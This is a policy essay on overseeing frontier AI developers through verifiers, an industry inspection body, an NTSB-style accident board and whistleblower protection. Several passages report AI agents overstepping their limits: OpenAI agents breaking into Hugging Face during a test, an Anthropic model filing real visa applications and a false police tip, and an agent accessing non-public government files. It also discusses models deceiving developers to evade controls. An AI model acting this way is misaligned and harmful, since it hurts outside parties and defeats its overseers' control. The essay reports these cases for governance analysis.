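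The evaluators also have to keep the companies willing to invite them. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, wrote a report on the summer's attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. They stood by their conclusions, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to make such allowances.

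Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings do not affect a developer's decisions. None of the agreements requires a company to stop a training run if an evaluator objects.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, extended the idea to more companies without making it much firmer. Each company promised safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies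 agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings are the nearest thing in American AI to the beginnings of INPO, but the accord creates no group of inspectors like the one INPO sent into plants within its first year or so.

### Who picks, who pays and what follows

| Scheme | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier may see | Who licenses it | What follows a bad finding |
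|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Developer, if it volunteers | Developer | Whatever the certifying body requires | Attorney general | No certificate, so no legal defence |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Whoever wants an audit | Whoever wants an audit | Whatever the client agrees to | Public register only | No set consequence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Evidence of compliance | No licence | Capped state penalties for violations |
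| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | CAISI | Report to CAISI; fines for violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Unredacted records | Commerce Department | Referral if a catastrophe is imminent; possible suspension of the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer for Accenture; some non-profits use their own money | From one narrow topic to near-employee access | Nobody | Publication, with redactions |
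| FINRA-style body, if it copied FINRA | The body itself | Member companies | Members' records | SEC-like agency | Fines or expulsion |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | No common rule | Nobody | Board committee oversees repairs |

Developers choose the verifier in nearly every row, and there is good experimental evidence about why this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For a random group of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other experts repeat some of the measurements.

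Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The new system changed the auditors' assignment, their payment and the use of repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Smoke is also far easier to measure than the risk from a frontier model, and a vaguer test makes it easier for an auditor who favors the company to be lenient.

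None of the bills in the table adopts the Gujarat design. ARI's blueprint comes closest, because in its last phase the developer would choose one verifier for each risk and the government would assign another. Disagreements between the two would also help expose a lenient verifier. Using two verifiers could be expensive, but there are only a few developers to examine.

Auditors' access has improved faster than the other features of oversight. METR now sees more of Anthropic than many statutory auditors would probably see under a basic compliance rule. Consequences for a failed audit are harder to add by agreement, because a company would have to give an outsider the power to stop its most valuable product.

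### Victor's case for an AI version of INPO

In a Los Angeles Times essay, David Victor distinguishes two jobs that regulators do. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid them. The other is to impose binding rules and punish those who break them. He argues that INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning and left punishment to others. He thinks AI needs the same approach because its risks are changing, the industry has the experts, and inspectors who do not know what to look for can be worse than none.

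Nuclear companies lend their best engineers to inspect rivals, but he expects that AI companies would not want to, because they could lose both the engineers and their secrets. He would instead hire from the many engineers who worry about keeping AI under control, and pay them well. He likes embedded evaluators but thinks Amodei's version is not independent enough. A consortium of companies would at least stop each developer from choosing its own examiner.

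The main reply is that INPO's members had strong reasons to obey it. They feared the NRC, and they shared liability for accidents. Under a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Congress first limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor, then raised the limit to $63 million in 1988 and tied it to inflation. It is now above $150 million. One owner's carelessness could therefore cost all the others money as well as harm their reputations. AI developers have no such liability pool, and no AI regulator has the NRC's powers.

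Victor agrees that self-regulation needs a credible threat from government. He gave KPBS the example of the electricity industry, which set up a body to keep the grid reliable after a major blackout in the northeastern United States. That body's later history supports his critics. Its standards were voluntary, and in August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory, with fines for violations and a federal agency to approve the standards.

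Bhardwaj favours private oversight but thinks it works only inside a system of public authority. Otherwise, he warns, companies can use the language of safety to form a cartel, slow their rivals or delay real regulation.

The offshore oil industry has tried to copy INPO. In 2011, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended that oil companies create their own safety institute. It warned that INPO would be hard to reproduce because oil companies competed hard and guarded their technology, while most nuclear utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies. The commission also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside that group. Like the oil companies, AI companies compete fiercely and lobby heavily.

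Congress could create some of the missing conditions by requiring frontier developers to join an inspection body and share the cost of one another's accidents. The AI policy researcher Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that lawmakers adapt the nuclear system of strict liability and compulsory insurance to AI. Insurers would have a reason to care about inspection results, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. Adapting the system would be difficult while nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, though nuclear insurers also began with little accident data.

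An AI version of INPO would suit some risks better than others. Victor told KPBS that nuclear power is mainly a precedent for the risks of operating a technology, and that the risks of inventing one need other precedents, such as the rules for genetic engineering. Inspectors from rival companies could judge how well a developer protects its model weights, supervises its agents and responds to alarms, because good practice in these areas is fairly similar across companies. They would have much more trouble deciding whether a new training method might produce a model that deceives its developers, because no company has long experience with that problem and the company under inspection would probably have the most relevant knowledge.

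## Independent investigation of accidents

Audits and peer reviews examine a company before anything has gone badly wrong. After an accident in American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates what happened. It cannot write safety rules or fine companies for breaking them.

Congress limited the Board's powers on purpose. A regulator is a poor judge of an accident's causes because it may have contributed to them by approving a bad design or turning down a fix, as the FAA did before the ValuJet fire. People who expect punishment or a lawsuit also tend to say as little as they can. Blame can also end an inquiry too early. After Three Mile Island, a court could have stopped at the operators' mistakes, while a safety investigator would also ask about the misleading valve light and the warning that Babcock & Wilcox had not sent. The FAA can still take away a pilot's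 licence, and victims can still sue.

### How the NTSB became independent

In the 1930s the Commerce Department ran the airways, regulated the airlines and investigated their crashes. When a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri in 1935 and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, the department put much of the blame on the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation aids.

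The work later passed to other agencies, and in 1967 Congress gave it to the NTSB, a new board inside the new Transportation Department. The board stayed in the department for only a few years. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the NTSB asked the FAA, which belonged to the same department, to require a better lock. The FAA instead made an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

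Congress voted later that year to take the Board out of the department. The law's stated reason, quoted in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, was that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies because transport accidents may expose failures by the department itself. The president nominates the five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. These rules do not fully protect the members. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed one, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

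### From the crash site to the vote

A major aviation investigation runs roughly like this:

1. The airline must notify the Board immediately and preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records until investigators take them over.
2. A team travels to the site. Its specialists divide into groups for engines, air traffic control, weather and so on.
3. The Board invites "parties", such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend technical experts. The FAA takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not.
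4. Investigators publish their factual reports in a public docket. The Board can subpoena records and question witnesses under oath at a hearing.
5. Board staff draft the conclusions without the parties, who may submit their own. The members then vote in public on the probable cause and the recommendations.

If a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over.

The party system gives the Board engineers who know the aircraft, but it also involves companies that may soon be defending themselves in court. A RAND study the Board commissioned warned about this conflict of interest around 2000. In June 2024 the Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a company executive discussed an open case with reporters.

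Accident investigators depend on records that other people keep. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. Workers had opened the panel at the factory without making the required record, and the cockpit voice recording was also lost. The National Transportation Safety Board still established the cause, but its subpoena power could not help it obtain the factory record, because none had been made.

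Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB report, including its conclusions, in a suit for damages, but courts generally let them use the investigators' factual reports. A company can't hide a broken part by handing it to the NTSB, but it doesn't have to fight over every sentence of the probable cause for fear that a jury will read it.

The Board's recommendations are not binding. The Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but may reject them. According to its annual report, the Board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations, and recipients have carried out 82 percent of the roughly 13,000 it has closed. That figure somewhat overstates compliance because it excludes recommendations that are still open. In 2025, the Board closed 17 aviation recommendations because the recipient had done enough and 8 because it had not.

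### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Within six weeks the National Transportation Safety Board had found that a helicopter route ran too close to the flight path to one of the runways. It issued two urgent recommendations, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once.

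The rest of the investigation took a year. On 27 January 2026 the Board adopted 50 recommendations. The most disputed was to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the position broadcasts of other aircraft and can warn pilots. Since 2020 most aircraft in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) traces the Board's recommendation of the technology back to 2008. A simulation described by the NTSB (2026) indicated that ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew a first warning 59 seconds before the collision and a second 35 seconds before it.

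In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the receivers. In the House, Transportation Committee chairman Sam Graves objected to the burden on private pilots. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports the Board's reply on cost, which was that a portable receiver can sell for as little as $400 and that American Airlines spent around $50,000 per aircraft to refit its Airbus A321s. The bill needed a two-thirds vote in the House under a fast-track procedure and fell one vote short.

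House leaders had a rival bill, the ALERT Act, and said it would address all 50 recommendations. The Board publicly disagreed. In a letter of 26 February, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told the committees they could not support the bill as written, and the Board published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its recommendations. The House passed its own reforms in April by 396 votes to 10 (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*), and talks with the Senate continued through the summer. The FAA's administrator said his agency could act on the receivers without Congress but would rather have direction from lawmakers. Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal on 17 November. According to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026), it includes the receivers, but negotiators had still not settled the rules for military aircraft.

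The Board got a flight route changed in weeks, but has waited 18 years for a rule that would cost aircraft owners money. Making its recommendations binding would bring back the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1974, because the Board would have to weigh costs, hear objections from industry and defend its own rules after the next crash. The Board influenced the 2026 bills through its evidence. It had put over 19,000 pages in the public docket, so anyone could check the House committees' claim to have covered its recommendations.

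### Near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport after the crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake at the same airport and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what happened, and NASA removes the names and publishes what others can use. If the reporter broke a rule unintentionally and files within ten days, the FAA normally does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

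Because reporting is voluntary, NASA cannot use the reports to calculate how often something goes wrong. Someone also has to act on the information. After the Washington collision, the NTSB examined flight data for the airport and counted 15,214 occasions in about three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within roughly one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data but did not recognize the danger, and the NTSB listed that failure among the causes of the collision.

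### Challenger and Columbia

Temporary commissions have investigated some accidents. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It reported about four months later that a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, and that NASA had come to accept the damage to these seals seen on earlier flights. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer had argued against the launch the night before. The commission recommended redesigning the seal and creating a stronger safety office that answered directly to NASA's head.

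On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and seven more people died. NASA called up an investigation board the same day under a plan it had made after Challenger. NASA had written the board's charter and supplied much of its staff, and after members of Congress complained, it loosened the charter and added outside members. In August the board reported that a piece of insulating foam had broken the edge of a wing during launch, and it gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. It also found that NASA had never really carried out the Rogers recommendation about safety, because although the new office existed, the programmes still funded the staff who checked their safety.

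The Rogers Commission did its work well and then dissolved, so nobody had the continuing job of asking NASA whether its safety office was independent. The NTSB keeps each recommendation open until it has judged the response, and this routine practice is probably one of its most useful.

### The chemical and cyber boards

In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate accidents at chemical plants. The board had no power to fine anyone, and the law barred the use of its conclusions in damages suits. It did not open until 1998, because the White House had not wanted to fund it. The law also required the board to make companies report accidents, but the board issued no rule on this until 2020, after a judge had ordered it to. Companies sometimes resisted the board. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, fought its subpoenas until a federal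 appeals court ruled against the company in 2014.

The Trump administration proposed to dissolve the Chemical Safety Board by October 2026, according to *Pou and DeSaulnier Lead 26 Congressmembers Demanding Preservation of Chemical Safety Board* (Office of Rep. Nellie Pou, 2025). The board was down to two of its five members when it publicly opposed the administration's plan to weaken chemical safety rules, according to the news summary *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* (Society of Environmental Journalists).

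The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden created it by executive order in May 2021 on the model of the NTSB. Senator Mark Warner had pressed for such a panel, while Representative Jim Langevin, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, doubted that the transport model would work for cybersecurity. The board sat in the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were officials and company executives with other full-time jobs, and it could not subpoena anyone. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into federal agencies through a software update, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

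The cyber board still produced one tough report, which concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group from reading American officials' email, and criticised the company's security culture. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which ended the board while it was studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. It would have been harder for a later department head to abolish the board if Congress had created it by law.

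### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI investigated and published its own report in August. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident separately.

Neither group had a legal right to be there, so both depended on OpenAI's consent and on the records it agreed to share. Those records were substantial enough for METR to describe the agents' reasoning and their communications with one another. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public learned far more from this than it would have from OpenAI alone. But both groups acknowledged to Reuters that their wish to stay welcome affected their editing. NTSB investigators don't face that pressure, because they don't need an invitation from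 Boeing to investigate.

An accident board would also want to investigate the human decisions behind an incident. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit sceptical of new AI rules, told a House hearing on 2 December that the incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environment, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chilson and METR have both said companies deliberately lowered their safeguards during such tests. The board would ask who approved the lower safeguards, what they thought could go wrong and whether anyone had objected. For that it would need emails and interviews as well as the agents' messages.

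Companies have mostly handled the other incidents of 2026 themselves, deciding what had happened and when to disclose it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form but submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department website. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in October. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government website for health statistics, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, according to *Profitable Panic* on the commentary blog AI Central.

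### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. The bill would create a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but would not make rules. It would also run an anonymous, voluntary system for reporting near misses, much like NASA's. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* presents the bill as a response to critics who say that AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own breaches.

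Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, followed on 18 November with the ROOT CAUSE Act. Their National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would have no enforcement power and would not assign liability. The article mentions rules on access to information but not subpoena power.

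Markey's bill is closer to the NTSB as it has been since 1974, and the ROOT CAUSE Act is closer to the NTSB of 1967. The difference matters more for an attack on a federal network, where CISA's own advice may have been at fault, than for an attack on a company. Luttrell's version would at least give the board a basis in law, which the cyber board never had. But according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would open a case only after a majority vote, under criteria that it would have to publish. The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident, so it cannot skip a politically awkward crash. An AI board could not investigate every odd thing an agent does, so it would need some discretion. Congress could limit that discretion by naming events that always require an investigation, such as an agent breaking into an outside organisation.

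Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January. Both also focus mainly on cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether either board could investigate if a model gave somebody real help with a biological weapon or deceived its developer inside the company's own systems.

More proposals deal with incident reporting than with investigation. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked senators on 30 September for more public information about incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. Some state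 laws already require reports, but companies write these themselves, so someone still has to check them.

The bills also differ in which incidents they cover. Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the California Democrat Ted Lieu two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, would require companies to report incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's definition is wider. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the Act's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control,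 and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke this.

In October 2026 the federal agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, does something significant that undermines the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Under the guidance, developers should keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting the system. This is a good list of what an investigator would need, and it is similar to what airlines have to do by law, but it is voluntary for AI developers.

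### What the current inquiries can obtain

Several official bodies have taken an interest in the 2026 incidents, and their powers vary a lot.

| Inquiry | Evidence it can demand | When others must preserve evidence | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, for comparison | Records, wreckage and testimony | From the moment of the accident | Yes |
| METR and Redwood Research | None | Never | Yes, with redactions |
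| Australian parliamentary committee | Witnesses and documents, in practice within Australia | After it asks | Usually |
| Federal Trade Commission | Records and testimony, once it opens an inquiry | Once a company expects an inquiry | Seldom, unless it brings a case |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None | Never | None promised |

In Australia, as in Britain, parliamentary hearings give witnesses some of the protection that the NTSB's rules give, because parliamentary privilege stops lawyers from using a witness's evidence against that witness in court. But the members asking the questions are seldom engineers, and the people who ran OpenAI's agents work in another country.

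The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has much stronger tools. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But its job is to police unfair and deceptive business practices, so it will want to establish blame by finding out whether a company misled the public or was careless with other people's data. A company that receives the FTC's demands will send them to its lawyers, and if the commission closes the case without action, other developers may never learn what went wrong.

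The House caucus, which three representatives launched on 19 November, plans to respond quickly to incidents by bringing together developers, experts and officials to brief members (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026), a useful start on a subject where the White House opposes regulation. But a caucus is a voluntary group of legislators, so a developer could decline its invitation, or attend and say only what it had already published.

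Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and at the 2 December hearing House Democrats promised to investigate AI companies once they take control in January. The House's Boeing inquiry is an encouraging precedent because it uncovered the test pilot's alarming simulator session. But committees choose their cases for political reasons, and a new majority can drop them.

None of these bodies combines a standing right to a developer's records, a duty on the developer to preserve them and a duty on the investigator to publish. The duty to preserve records may be the most urgent of the three. Regulators specify the recorders that an airliner carries, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves which logs to keep and for how long. Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators could in principle run the same system again under the same conditions, but only if the company had kept that version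 of the model and a record of its instructions and tools.

A law that demanded candid records would also create evidence for plaintiffs. Hoefer warns that a report describing what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, and he is unlikely to accept a general immunity for companies that report their mistakes. Aviation didn't need one. The FAA is lenient with the individual pilot or mechanic who reports a mistake, but the airline can still be sued. An AI law could similarly protect engineers who file near-miss reports and keep a board's conclusions out of damages suits, while leaving the underlying facts available to the courts.

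## Whistleblower protection

An accident board can learn only what people and records inside a company reveal after something has gone wrong. Some of those people may have known about the danger much earlier. Whistleblower laws try to make it safe for them to speak up then, mainly by giving them a claim against an employer who retaliates. The United States has no single law of this kind for private companies. Congress has protected workers one industry at a time, and each time it has had to settle six things:

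1. Who is covered. Some laws protect only employees, others also contractors and former staff.
2. Which warnings count. The law may protect reports of lawbreaking only, or reports of danger too.
3. Who may receive the warning, such as a manager, an agency, Congress or the press.
4. What counts as retaliation, beyond firing.
5. Who must prove why the employer acted.
6. What a worker who wins receives.

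Many retaliation cases depend on who bears the burden of proof, because an employer rarely writes down that it fired someone for complaining and can usually find another reason, such as a missed deadline.

### What each precedent added

In November 1978, less than five months before Three Mile Island, Congress barred nuclear companies and their contractors from punishing workers who reported safety violations. The Labor Department could order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay, but workers had only 30 days to complain. Vera English, a technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, lost her job in 1984 after reporting radioactive contamination in her laboratory. An administrative judge ruled for her, but the Labor Secretary dismissed her complaint because she had filed it too late.

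Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1992. It also confirmed that a complaint to one's own managers was protected, and changed the burden of proof. The worker now has to show only that the complaint contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the complaint. Congress had put a similar test in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal civil servants.

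The aviation law of 2000 added time limits, an investigation and a hearing to this test. The Labor Department can order the employer to take the worker back while the case continues. Later laws adopted the procedure by referring to it. The 2000 law covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress explicitly added aircraft manufacturers only in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes.

Sarbanes-Oxley extended the model to finance in 2002. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, had warned the company's chairman about its accounting in August 2001. Within days an outside lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The Act protected employees of public companies who reported fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress, and let them go to federal court if the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide their case. It also required audit committees to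 set up a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial awards for whistleblowers. A person whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. The Act also doubled back pay for some workers who suffer retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. A 2011 SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements.

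### How often whistleblowers win

Workers seldom win formal rulings. In 2007, the law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, employees had won 3.6 percent of cases at the Labor Department's first stage and 6.5 percent of appeals to its judges. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the senators who wrote the provision, Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, protested that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the public company, a loophole Congress closed in 2010.

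These figures make the laws look weaker than they are, because many employers settle. The Government Accountability Office found that workers obtained a favourable outcome in about 21 percent of the whistleblower cases that the Labor Department closed in fiscal 2007, nearly all through settlements. Nobody knows how many of the unsuccessful complaints had merit.

Whistleblowers can also die before their cases are heard. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint under the aviation law in January 2017. He died in March 2024, three months before his scheduled hearing.

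The evidence for cash awards is more encouraging. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in a 2010 paper. In health care, people who reveal overcharging of the government can claim a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent elsewhere. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given a much worse job.

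The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion in awards since its programme began, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2026) credits whistleblowers with helping the government recover $5.3 billion in fiscal 2025 under a separate fraud law, the False Claims Act. These totals show that insiders have valuable information about fraud, which leaves a trail of payments, but they are weaker evidence that rewards would prompt insiders to warn about accidents.

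### Warnings that nobody acted on

In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned the company's managers in writing that the rockets' seals could fail and kill a crew. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol at first backed its engineers' advice not to fly, but its managers reversed the recommendation after NASA objected. Thiokol sidelined Boisjoly and another engineer, Allan McDonald, after they testified to the presidential commission. Members of Congress intervened, and McDonald went on to lead the redesign of the booster. Boisjoly soon left the company.

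Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged his superiors in June 2018 to stop production because tired workers were making mistakes. The factory kept running, and the first MAX crashed that October. Investigators mainly blamed the flight software and the approval process, so stopping production might not have prevented the crash. Pierson's warning is still a good example of the limits of retaliation law, which can protect employees from being punished for a warning but can't make the company act on it.

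Protection against retaliation would not have helped the Thiokol engineers the night before the Challenger launch, because they had already warned the people who could stop it. The nuclear whistleblower law had an advantage because it protected reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could order a plant to shut down.

### The right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported on the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the demand and released former employees from the agreements.

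In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism by staff;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other routes have failed.

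The signatories also said that existing law did not help them much, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Unlike a nuclear worker, who can point to a broken rule among the thousands the regulator has written, an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to train usually has no rule to cite.

### How California and Congress fill the gap

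California's SB 53 fills this gap in two ways. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also makes the company's published safety framework legally binding, so California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a reasonable belief that the company has ignored it.

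The first protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law does not define this group clearly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it could include most of a laboratory's security staff or only a few members of its safety team. The danger they report must also meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, whereas New York's general whistleblower law can protect a warning about serious harm to a single person. California legislators also removed contractors from the bill, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed to opponents' objections.

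California's AI law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, update the person who made a report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The channel resembles the audit-committee channel in Sarbanes-Oxley. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the briefing rule does not apply to an officer or director accused in the report. Employers must also notify staff of their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

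California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though the worker can also sue for damages. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene after a report of danger if the company has broken no law. A Californian in Boisjoly's position would be better protected from his employer, but the official who received his warning might be unable to stop the launch. The attorney general's first annual summary of reports is due by 1 January 2027, so there are no results yet.

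The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer, not just frontier developers. They could tell a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress about violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

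| Protection | Precedent | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of danger without lawbreaking | Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, above the catastrophic threshold | Yes, if the company failed to respond |
| Employer must disprove retaliation once the worker shows a link | Nuclear law, as amended in 1992; aviation law | Yes | Yes, by reference to the aviation law |
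| Anonymous channel that reaches directors | Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | No |
| Federal lawsuit if the Labor Department is slow | Sarbanes-Oxley | Not needed; the worker can sue in state court | Yes, after 180 days |
| Double back pay | Dodd-Frank | No | Yes |
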